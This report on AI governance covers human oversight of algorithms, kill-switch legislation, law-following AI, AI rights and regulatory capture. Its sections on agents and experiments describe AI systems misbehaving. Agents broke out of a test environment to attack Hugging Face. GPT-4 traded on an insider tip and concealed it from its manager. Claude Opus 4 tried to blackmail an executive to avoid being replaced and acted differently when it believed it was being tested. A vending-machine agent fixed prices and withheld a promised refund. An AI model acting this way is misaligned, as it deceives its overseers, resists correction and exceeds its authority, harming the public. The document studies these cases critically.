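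- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so good results alone don't prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs showed snow, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

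The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how both conditions can fail. For several years, the tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parliament had created the benefit to help working parents pay for childcare, and many foreign residents were entitled to it. Two parents with the same job, income and childcare bills could get different scores because only one was a Dutch citizen, so the model failed the tracking condition.

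An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty, received no information about why the model had given them high scores, and so could hardly have understood what it was doing. The official's review therefore didn't meet the tracing condition, though somebody else could still have met it, such as a manager who understood the model and accepted responsibility for its effects. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, since officials also treated small mistakes in paperwork as fraud.

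A system can meet one condition without the other. For example, a model that an office buys might meet the tracking condition because it responds only to the legally relevant facts, but fail the tracing condition because the supplier's engineers have all left and nobody can explain how it works.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that even a system that meets both conditions can serve bad ends. Their theory also doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track, since it allows for those of legislators as well as designers and operators. For a benefits office, the obvious choice is the reasons that parliament wrote into the statute, but there is no such choice for a chatbot that people use in a hundred countries.

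The conditions are useful partly because an inspector could test them. To check tracking, the inspector could change one fact at a time in a claim and see whether the decision changes when it should. To check tracing, they could ask the office to name the person who can explain a decision and will answer for it.

### How well people oversee algorithms

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

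An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign them. A requirement that overseers have discretion to override the system is harder to evade, but people are poor judges of when to override it. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial-recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" input. The usual suggestion is to give overseers an explanation of each output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

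Green also found evidence that human oversight can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of the wrong risk scores from a faulty tool. They could also see other information about each family, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

He also objects that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The detectives had been careless, but they hadn't chosen the software, which the police chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. The chief still blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

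The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre later tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much borrowed money to pay back, then trained simple prediction models on the results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

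In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. They paid every professional according to how well one of that person's chosen applicants performed.

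The professionals were as likely to follow discriminatory advice from the AI as fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Fair advice reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The research centre has described these results in two ways that seem to conflict. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored" the advice, whereas the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed biased and fair systems equally. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues helps to reconcile the two descriptions. It reports that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, and someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would match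 the advice about half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that professionals don't treat biased advice differently from fair advice, but only weak evidence that they obey machines blindly.

The stakes were only a few euros. The generic models were also more accurate in the researchers' checks, at about 91% compared with 85%, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. But this incentive makes the experiment more realistic, since employers and banks can face the same conflict between earning more and avoiding discrimination.

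Chatbots can mislead trained overseers too. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial was small, but it suggests that people trained in using AI can still be prone to automation bias.

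Many people who use AI agents stop approving each step. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work. That may be sensible for programming, where people can undo most mistakes. The figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

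### One person and hundreds of agents

Even perfect overseers couldn't approve every action of a large group of agents. If *n* agents each act once every *t* seconds, and a person needs *r* seconds to check an action, the number of people who have to be checking at any moment is

*n* × *r* / *t*

Checking every action of 700 agents, roughly the number that joined the July attack on Hugging Face, would take 2,100 people if each agent acted every 10 seconds and each check took 30 seconds. A company that had to pay that many people would have little reason to use agents at all.

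Checking only the dangerous actions would take much less work. If each check took a minute, three people on duty at all times could have checked all 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and reviewers would have needed to know in advance which ones to watch.

Rare dangers are also easier to miss. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing AI agents' commands might see thousands of harmless ones before a dangerous one, so they could well miss an even larger share of the dangerous ones.

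Companies can use automated monitors to flag suspicious actions for people to review, but monitors miss things and agents can learn to evade them. In September 2026, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act to improve the tools for overseeing agents. WLRN reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop guidelines on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would help overseers who don't know how many agents are running or whose they are, but people would still see only a small sample of what the agents do.

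### Better conditions for overseers

Some of these failures come from poor working conditions. Overseers should do better with more time, fewer cases and access to the original documents rather than just a score. Green reports that it also helps to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, so that they can compare the two. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green considers it an open question how well oversight could work at best, and further research may find better methods.

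Human judgement is also worth paying for in some decisions. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A bank could let software handle the clear applications and give its staff an hour for each of the others. But companies usually buy these systems to save staff time, so they have a motive to cut that hour to ten minutes if the law allows it.

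Green would rather have oversight focus on the institution that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting one, a public agency would have to make a written case that the algorithm suits the decision and is reliable. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need experiments showing that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology.

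Under this proposal, the role of people would depend on how much discretion a decision requires. Software might calculate a payment from a fixed table of incomes with little supervision. But a person should decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, which requires discretion, and should use software to help only if research shows that it improves the decision.

This proposal seems a better protection than Article 14 on its own, because it adds collective control over whether to use a system at all. It would also have required the Dutch tax authority to show that its officials could spot the model's errors. But elected bodies can approve bad systems, as the Dutch parliament did with SyRI, and the proposal is for public agencies, so it would not give elected bodies a vote on what private companies such as OpenAI test.

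### The AI Kill Switch Act

American legislators have proposed legally requiring private developers to keep a working way to shut down a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, provided the developer or operator offers the technology to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

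These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Milder measures make it easier to act early, because officials may hesitate to switch off a system that a hospital is using.

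The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. It also covers cases where a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that nobody intended, even if no one is hurt. Officials could therefore intervene before anyone died, but not before an incident had happened. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

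The bill's exception for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is a serious gap. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ends when agents escape. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its July exercise qualified. The bill also leaves unclear whether the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would extend to a model that a company doesn't release. The bill would cover OpenAI because of its public products, and the text can be read to include the company's internal models too.

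Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and officials could then check compliance by audit or inspection. DW objects that this still relies on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A switch controlled by the government would have its own dangers, since hackers or a hostile president could use it to shut down services that millions of people need.

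Cooperation depends partly on the penalties, which could reach $20 million for each day that a company violated an order. If one model brought in half of a company's $20 billion annual revenue, it would earn about $27 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than switching the model off. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge for long.

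TechTarget notes that developers may find a kill switch hard to build. A company can easily stop a model on its own servers, but it can't switch off published copies or any that an agent has made on someone else's computer. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which could let officials act before the model copies itself, if someone notices in time.

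## Requiring AI systems themselves to obey the law

Critics object that law can't control an AI agent, because it has no savings for a court to take, no career to ruin and, as far as anyone knows, no fear of prison. Legislators have mostly aimed their rules at the people and companies behind the agents instead. But a company can't check every action of hundreds of agents, and a kill switch doesn't help until somebody notices a reason to use it. Another approach is to build agents that refuse to break the law even when nobody is watching.

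Agents built to obey the law might have helped in July 2026. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered the test. Ordinary criminal law is much clearer, since a person who breaks into another company's servers commits a crime in most countries. An agent built to obey the same law would have stayed inside its test environment. However, OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, so it might have removed this one too.

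### Hanson's case for law over values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law To Values", that people should care less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether those robots obey the same laws as people. People live peacefully beside neighbours whose religion and politics they dislike. His main comparison, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, is that once robots are vastly more capable than people, choosing which robots to live with will be like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't have many skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on a small share of an enormous economy.

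Laws are easier to agree on than values. But law restrains only those who can't overpower its enforcers, and retirees are safe partly because the police are stronger than the thieves. Hanson's picture depends on robots enforcing the law against other robots on behalf of humans. They might do so because a robot that steals from humans could later steal from other robots.

History suggests that this protection can fail. White settlers in Georgia relied on courts, contracts and land titles in dealing with one another, but they still wanted the Cherokee's land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government expelled most of the Cherokee six years later anyway, and the settlers' own property law survived. Humans would therefore be much safer with robots that obeyed the law even when they could get away with breaking it.

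### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially for governments, should be legally required to obey the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their operator loyally and break the law whenever that helps. A henchman may still obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. It could also be a better criminal than a human, because prosecutors can't offer it a lighter sentence for testifying against its operator, who may also be able to erase its memory.

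The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 about a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the penalties. Hart, by contrast, described people who accept legal rules as a standard for their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to behave like the people Hart described, whether or not a machine can fully accept a rule.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. The law already does roughly the reverse with young children, who have rights but few duties. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of people having duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. They argue that agents should have duties because agents can reason about rules and change what they do. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract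 its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Requiring AI systems themselves to obey the law needs less legal invention than it seems to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares such systems with existing bodies that can act in law without full legal personhood, including some in Spain. Under Spanish tax law, for instance, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can be a taxpayer.

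The agents wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law on injuring others. They are open to letting an agent take some legal risks, as businesses do when the law is unclear. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, search for recent changes and, in hard cases, consult a lawyer.

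A law-following AI agent would refuse if its operator ordered a crime. Similarly, under American law, employees have no duty to carry out illegal instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Human officers might refuse or warn someone, which is one reason would-be dictators need many willing helpers. AI agents that followed illegal orders would remove that obstacle.

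It's less clear how an agent should respond when the government's lawyers approve the order. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner wouldn't be torture under American law. An agent that deferred to official legal advice would have accepted this. One that relied on its own reading of the law could have refused, but it might also refuse a lawful order from an elected government, perhaps because of how a private company had trained it. Sending disputed orders to a court would be better than either approach, but too slow for some military decisions.

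Even if AI agents had legal duties of their own, developers and operators would still have to make sure that their agents followed the law, and could face fines or damages if they didn't. For the riskiest uses, they would have to show that an agent follows the law before getting permission to deploy it. To illustrate why someone has to remain responsible, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison whose AI warden fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which damages his eyesight. He could sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, but not an AI one, because the statute applies only to a "person". If the state is also immune, he has nobody to sue.

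The proposal also depends on ordinary regulation to keep developers from relaxing the constraint. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer henchmen, because an agent that refuses illegal work is less useful to anyone who wants it done. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to relax the constraint.

### An agent with an inside tip

Suppose an investment firm tells an agent to raise its quarterly profit. The agent then receives an email from an employee of another company, who reveals that the company is about to announce a merger. The shares will probably jump. American courts can make an inside trader give up the profit *g* and pay a civil penalty of up to three times that amount. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, the average value of the trade is

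*g* − 4*pg*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 25%. If a henchman estimated the risk at 10% and ignored possible criminal charges, it would make the trade.

A law-following agent would not let the decision depend on *p*. It would notice that the information was important and not yet public, conclude that trading on it was probably illegal, decline to trade, and alert the firm's lawyers. If a manager ordered the trade anyway, the agent would refuse.

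The offence also depends on what the trader knew, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can know anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could presume an agent knows whatever is in its input, such as the email. It could also look at the agent's written reasoning, though this doesn't always show how a model reached its decision. They also suggest that legislators could write separate offences for agents, with no mental element. This last option would probably be best for safety, because the public needs the agent not to make the trade, whether or not anyone could blame it.

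### Experiments on lawbreaking

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm. Its manager had demanded better results but also disapproved of insider trading. When GPT-4 received an insider tip about a merger, it traded on it in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and it usually concealed the real reason when reporting to the manager. It made the trade less often when told beforehand not to do anything illegal.

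GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam that same year, so ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain its behaviour. The example shows that an AI system can know a rule without being motivated to follow it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model handling the company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version of the scenario, it attempted blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated the situation was real, but in about 7% of runs where it stated it was being tested. Hernandez Delgado likewise warns of agents that seem to comply under evaluation but break the law once oversight weakens.

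Both experiments put models under unusual pressure, so we can't infer from their rates how often an agent would commit a crime in an ordinary office. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests more typical work by giving agents harmless requests that they could carry out either lawfully or in breach of EU law, and checking which action they choose. Scaling up the model didn't make its conduct more lawful. But the benchmark tests only single steps, so it would miss an agent that broke the law through a series of individually innocent actions.

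Developers have since replaced all of these models, but newer ones still have the problem. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending-machine company. The model arranged with rival agents to fix prices, which is a crime in the United States, and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. It may have recognised that this was a simulation, and these examples come from a few runs, so they don't show how often it behaves this way. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because the target was real and some of the agents had noted that they weren't supposed to attack it.

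Training can make AI systems less likely to break the law, but others can undo that training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can restrict who retrains a model on its own servers, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, a criminal can retrain a law-following agent at home to help commit crimes.

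### Legal alignment

Even if developers could make an agent follow rules reliably, someone would still have to choose the rules. Companies now mostly do this themselves. OpenAI's "Model Spec", which describes how its models should behave, instructs them to comply with applicable laws, but OpenAI wrote the other rules itself. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose relying more on rules that democratic institutions have already made. Like Nemitz, they argue that the public can hold legislators to account, and they add that courts test statutes in real disputes. When parliament changes a law, the standard for the agent changes too, although engineers still have to make sure that the agent uses the new version.

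Kolt and colleagues describe three uses of law in designing AI systems:

| Use of law | What it would mean for the trading agent |
|---|---|
| Rules to follow | It doesn't trade on inside information, just as a human trader shouldn't |
| Methods of interpretation | If its instructions say "act fairly", it looks at similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction |
| Models for relationships | Like a human agent, it stays within the authority the firm gave it and asks when its instructions are unclear |

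Methods of interpretation matter because companies' principles for their models can conflict, and can be as vague as the ethics codes of the 2010s. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an exercise in which members of the public proposed principles for a model. One proposal said that AI should accept people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, while another said that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Judges have long used conventions called canons to settle such problems. For example, they often prefer a specific rule to a general one when the two conflict. The paper adapts canons to guide how models apply their principles.

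*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends combining general principles with examples of decided cases, so that a model learns both the principles and how to extend them. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2001 argument that computers couldn't do legal reasoning because they couldn't judge which principle made two cases alike. Sunstein allowed that this might change, and models are now much better at such comparisons.

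A model that uses a judge's methods still lacks a judge's authority. Someone who loses in court can read the reasons and appeal, while a person an agent refuses to help may have no one to complain to. The company would still choose which laws the agent follows and how strictly. Kolt and colleagues want developers to disclose these choices and let outsiders test the results. They treat legal alignment as a minimum standard to supplement, not replace, regulation of companies.

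Some AI researchers would have AI systems follow human preferences instead of the law. One commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of O'Keefe's proposal, argued that a system that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of the law against murder, but people disagree about taxes, privacy and how much risk a company may impose on its neighbours, and a system that follows preferences has to decide whose to follow. Democracies usually settle such disagreements through legislation, so following the law seems fairer than following either the operator or the developer.

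### Gaps, loopholes and foreign laws

A perfectly law-abiding agent could still do a lot of harm. American law punishes competing companies that agree to fix prices, but it generally doesn't punish companies that keep prices high without an agreement. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than they would have under competition, without communicating with one another. Law-following agents could do the same to real customers until legislators changed the law.

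Other rules work only because people are slow and can't be everywhere. In 1981 the American football coach Barry Switzer overheard an executive at an athletics meeting talking about the possible sale of a company, and he and his friends bought shares. A federal court later ruled that he hadn't broken the law, because the executive had not betrayed a confidence for personal gain. This exception is fairly harmless when people only overhear such information by chance, but an AI agent could search millions of documents for accidental leaks and trade on them routinely.

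Legislators also write many rules assuming that people will sometimes break them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even when a passenger urgently needs a hospital. Legislators could add exceptions, but they would have to do so for thousands of old rules whose drafters never imagined perfect obedience.

An agent told to maximise profit also has a reason to look for loopholes. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat learned that a larger firm was about to buy the drug company he worked for. He bought options on a similar company instead of shares in his own, and that company's share price rose after the deal was announced. In 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. Agents could try thousands of such variations before a court ruled on the first one.

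Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI agents should follow the purpose of a law as well as its words, as good lawyers are supposed to do. This would help when the purpose is clear, but many laws are compromises between groups that wanted different things. Kolt and colleagues also warn that developers who train a model to do well on a test of legal compliance may accidentally teach it to break the law in ways the test doesn't detect.

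An agent also has to know which country's law applies. EU law forbids trading by anyone who knows, or ought to know, that they have inside information, so Switzer might well have lost in Europe. An agent might run on a server in Ireland for a user in Texas and buy shares in Tokyo. Following the strictest law would be reasonable for insider trading, but if agents did this with every law, the government with the harshest censorship could decide what they told people everywhere else. Lawyers have rules for choosing between legal systems, but those rules can be hard to apply even in a single lawsuit, and an agent may have to choose many times a minute.

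### Unjust laws

Courts and legislators sometimes make terrible laws. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded American citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI agent that obeyed every valid statute would have complied. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system clearly must not comply with laws supporting slavery or genocide, and they mention international human rights as one possible test of national law. Someone would then have to decide when a law violates human rights. If the developer decides, the agent loses some of its democratic authority, and if the government decides, the test offers little protection against that government.

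The problem is smaller for laws that only permit something bad. An agent can usually refuse to take part without breaking any law, just as a doctor can decline to perform a legal operation. Law-following AI therefore doesn't require an agent to carry out every lawful order, and developers can add ethical limits.

Perfect obedience could also make bad laws last longer. Some unjust laws fell partly because people broke them openly, as Black Americans did when they sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960. A government could enforce an unjust law more easily if most of its society's work depended on agents that never resisted such laws. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues value the possibility of resisting law. But an agent that decides for itself when to disobey is hard to control and may be wrong. It seems safer to leave civil disobedience to humans and require agents to refuse only the most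 extreme commands.

More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

### Private-law rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. These private-law rights govern dealings between individuals and companies, and don't include the right to vote. They are meant to give AI systems a selfish reason to keep the peace, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on training them to respect the law.

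Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans. Humans may want to switch it off or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals. Both sides would be better off if they left each other alone, but each has a reason to strike first because it can't trust the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help much, because neither side could rely on the other to keep it. Contracts could help by creating many small exchanges that benefit both sides, so that either side would lose all future exchanges if it attacked.

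Suppose trade with humans is worth 10 units a year to an AI system for 20 years, or 200 in total. A successful attack would be worth 300, and a failed one would be worth nothing. The system would do better by trading as long as its chance of winning is below two-thirds. Without rights, the system would have no trade to lose, so even a small chance of winning would make the attack worthwhile.

The main objection is that attacking becomes more attractive than trading as AI improves, because a more capable system is more likely to win and humans have less to sell it. If trade were worth only 2 units a year, or 40 in total, an AI would expect to gain more by attacking whenever its chance of success was above about 13%. The scheme would then fail when humans needed it most, for the same reason that Hanson's retirees are vulnerable.

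Salib and Goldstein can reply with the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Even if an AI system is better than humans at everything, it may gain by paying them to do simpler tasks so that it can do more valuable work. But the theory doesn't guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses and mules could still pull ploughs, but tractors had made the work of many of them worth less than the cost of feeding them.

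The rights could also weaken operational control. Property is of little use to a system that its developer can delete at any time, so the incentive may work only if the law also limits deletion and retraining. Those limits would protect dangerous systems as well as cooperative ones, and a system could use its property to pay for lawyers, computing power and lobbyists. Kolt and colleagues note that private-law rights might help humans and AI systems make credible promises to each other. But they don't think legal alignment requires these rights, and a legislature can require agents to obey the law without granting them.

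## Developers' influence over the rules

Companies that build AI systems already hire lobbyists. If these companies can weaken a bill before it passes, or persuade officials not to enforce it afterwards, the law may protect them better than it protects the public. Scholars call it regulatory capture when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

### Stigler's theory of capture

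The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. Politicians can supply these favours in return for the votes and campaign money they need. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airline in the United States since its creation in 1938.

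The public rarely stops such deals because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a weak rule saves five AI companies $100 million each and costs 250 million people $2 each. Both sides have $500 million at stake in total. But each company would spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to keep the rule, while hardly anyone would read a bill to save $2. If the public's loss is a slightly higher risk of an accident, people are even less likely to notice it.

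*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise seek it from those companies. It warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public may make capture more likely.

But concentrated interests don't always win. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes despite opposition from most of the large airlines, and the board closed a few years later. Stigler also worried mostly about rules that are too strict for newcomers, whereas many critics of AI companies fear rules that are too weak for everyone.

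### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. By this definition, a company hasn't captured policy if it persuades a legislator to fix a badly drafted clause, or if it lobbies hard and loses.

Researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They didn't contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

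In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Companies do this by shaping how officials think about AI, for example as a race against China that their country would lose if it regulated AI. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and companies' control over information in nine. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI that year were with industry.

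Expertise gives companies an advantage in these meetings. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with them to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can always produce more. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices that can't afford their own. The staffer said such expertise sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely, though that could be because some extreme proposals wouldn't work. Government is still short of technical expertise. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, quotes a commentator who says four governors acknowledged this November that government doesn't understand AI well enough to regulate it.

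Companies can hire officials as well as advise them. Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped it. Officials who hope for such a job might be lenient with future employers while still in government. The experts disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, but several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

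Some companies also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, where the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was reviewing the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to move. That October Bonta announced that he wouldn't oppose the restructuring, and he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

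Bonta counted keeping the company in California as a success, although his job was to protect charitable assets and the public. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democracies even when it asks for nothing, because voters blame politicians when companies stop investing. California gets well over half of its general revenue from personal income tax, and the richest 1% of taxpayers usually pay around 40% of that tax or more. Many of them own technology shares. A governor knows this without hearing it from a lobbyist, and he may be right that residents would suffer if the companies left.

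Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured in early 2024, though many worried about the industry's influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture. The most common patterns were claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and disputed interpretations of existing law. These cases are good evidence that companies try to influence the rules, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because lawmakers can still pass a regulation after companies argue against it.

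### California's SB 1047 and its successor

SB 1047 is a good test case because we can compare the original bill with the amended version. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In August, legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the Attorney General's power to punish careless developers before they caused harm. Anthropic had asked for these kinds of changes, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned their rival xAI, supported it.

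Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. California's legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it hasn't overridden any governor's veto since about 1980. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on a replacement. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Her start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had campaigned against the bill. The group's report in June 2025 favoured more transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

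| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely, starting before they train it | No requirement |
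| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Generally within 15 days |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

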